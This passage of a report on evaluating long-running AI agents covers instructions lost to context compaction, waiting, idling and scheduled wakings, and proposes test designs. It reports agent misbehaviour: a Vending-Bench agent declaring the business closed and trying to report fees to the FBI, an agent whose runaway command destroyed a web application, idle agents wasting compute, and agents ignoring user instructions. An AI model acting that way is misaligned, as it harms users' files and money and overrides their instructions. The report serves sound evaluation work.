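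For the instruction to survive 28 compactions 99 percent of the time, the harness could lose it in no more than about one compaction in 2,800. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take roughly 8,400 compactions without a loss. The calculation treats the compactions as independent, which may be too pessimistic, because a summary that has kept the instruction once may state it prominently and make the next summary more likely to keep it.

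A developer can keep important instructions from being lost by storing them outside the conversation and having the harness add them again after every compaction. The harness can also enforce a rule itself, for example by blocking any email deletion the user hasn't approved, which works even if the rule is missing from the model's context.

Li and colleagues' survey found no safety benchmark up to March 2026 that tested whether such instructions survive compaction. A direct test would need at least three versions of the same job. In the first, the user gives the instruction and the harness compacts the conversation before the agent has a reason to delete anything. In the second, the instruction stays in full view throughout. In the third, the user never gives it. The third version is necessary because a cautious agent might ask for approval anyway, and a tester could then wrongly conclude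 that the instruction had survived.

The scorer should also read the summary to check whether compaction dropped the instruction. If the instruction is still there and the agent ignores it, compaction is at most indirectly to blame. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports of ignored instructions, so ignored and dropped instructions are about equally common in their collection.

### Waiting, idling and waking on a schedule

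Waiting has the least evidence of the three. Much of what exists is old, and it consists mainly of stories about individual runs.

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending machine over many months. The agent orders stock, waits for deliveries and pays a $2 daily fee. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived before it had, and could not restock the machine. It then declared the business closed, which the simulation didn't allow, and when the daily fees continued, it tried to report them to the FBI as a crime.

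The first error was in how the agent waited, because it acted on the expected delivery date without checking that the goods had arrived. The model is now very old, and the episode doesn't show how often a current one would make the same mistake. The benchmark's main score, the agent's final wealth, also depends on pricing, purchasing and everything else the agent does, so it doesn't measure waiting separately.

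*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Stefan Szeider, 2025) describes 18 runs in which six models had a memory that lasted between steps but no task. Some set themselves projects and carried them out over many steps, while others examined their own reasoning or wrote about their own nature. What they did depended strongly on the model. The software kept prompting the agents to continue, so the study tested what they do when made to act without a goal, not whether they can leave a system alone when there is nothing to do.

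Anthropic reported something similar from the second phase of Project Vend (December 2025), in which AI agents ran small shops in its offices. Two of the agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This was harmless apart from the cost, but an idle agent with access to files or payments would have more ways to cause trouble.

Agents also have to wait for programs that are still running. In the Antigravity report from Saw_Moe, the command that destroyed the web application had been running for more than 16 minutes when the agent identified it as the cause. Stopping it after one minute might have saved some of the files. An agent should wait for a long software build but not for a deletion that should take a second, so a test would need examples of both. It could score whether the agent checks on the process, whether it starts a second copy by mistake,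 and whether it reports success before the original process has finished.

Scheduled agents, which a timer wakes to look for new work, combine several of these problems, and there seems to be no good public test of them. An agent that wakes every 15 minutes does so about 35,000 times a year, and usually it should do nothing. If it took an unwanted action on one waking in 10,000, it would take three or four a year. A benchmark with a few hundred wakings would probably record no such actions, and one that gave the agent a job every time it woke would not test its ability to do nothing.
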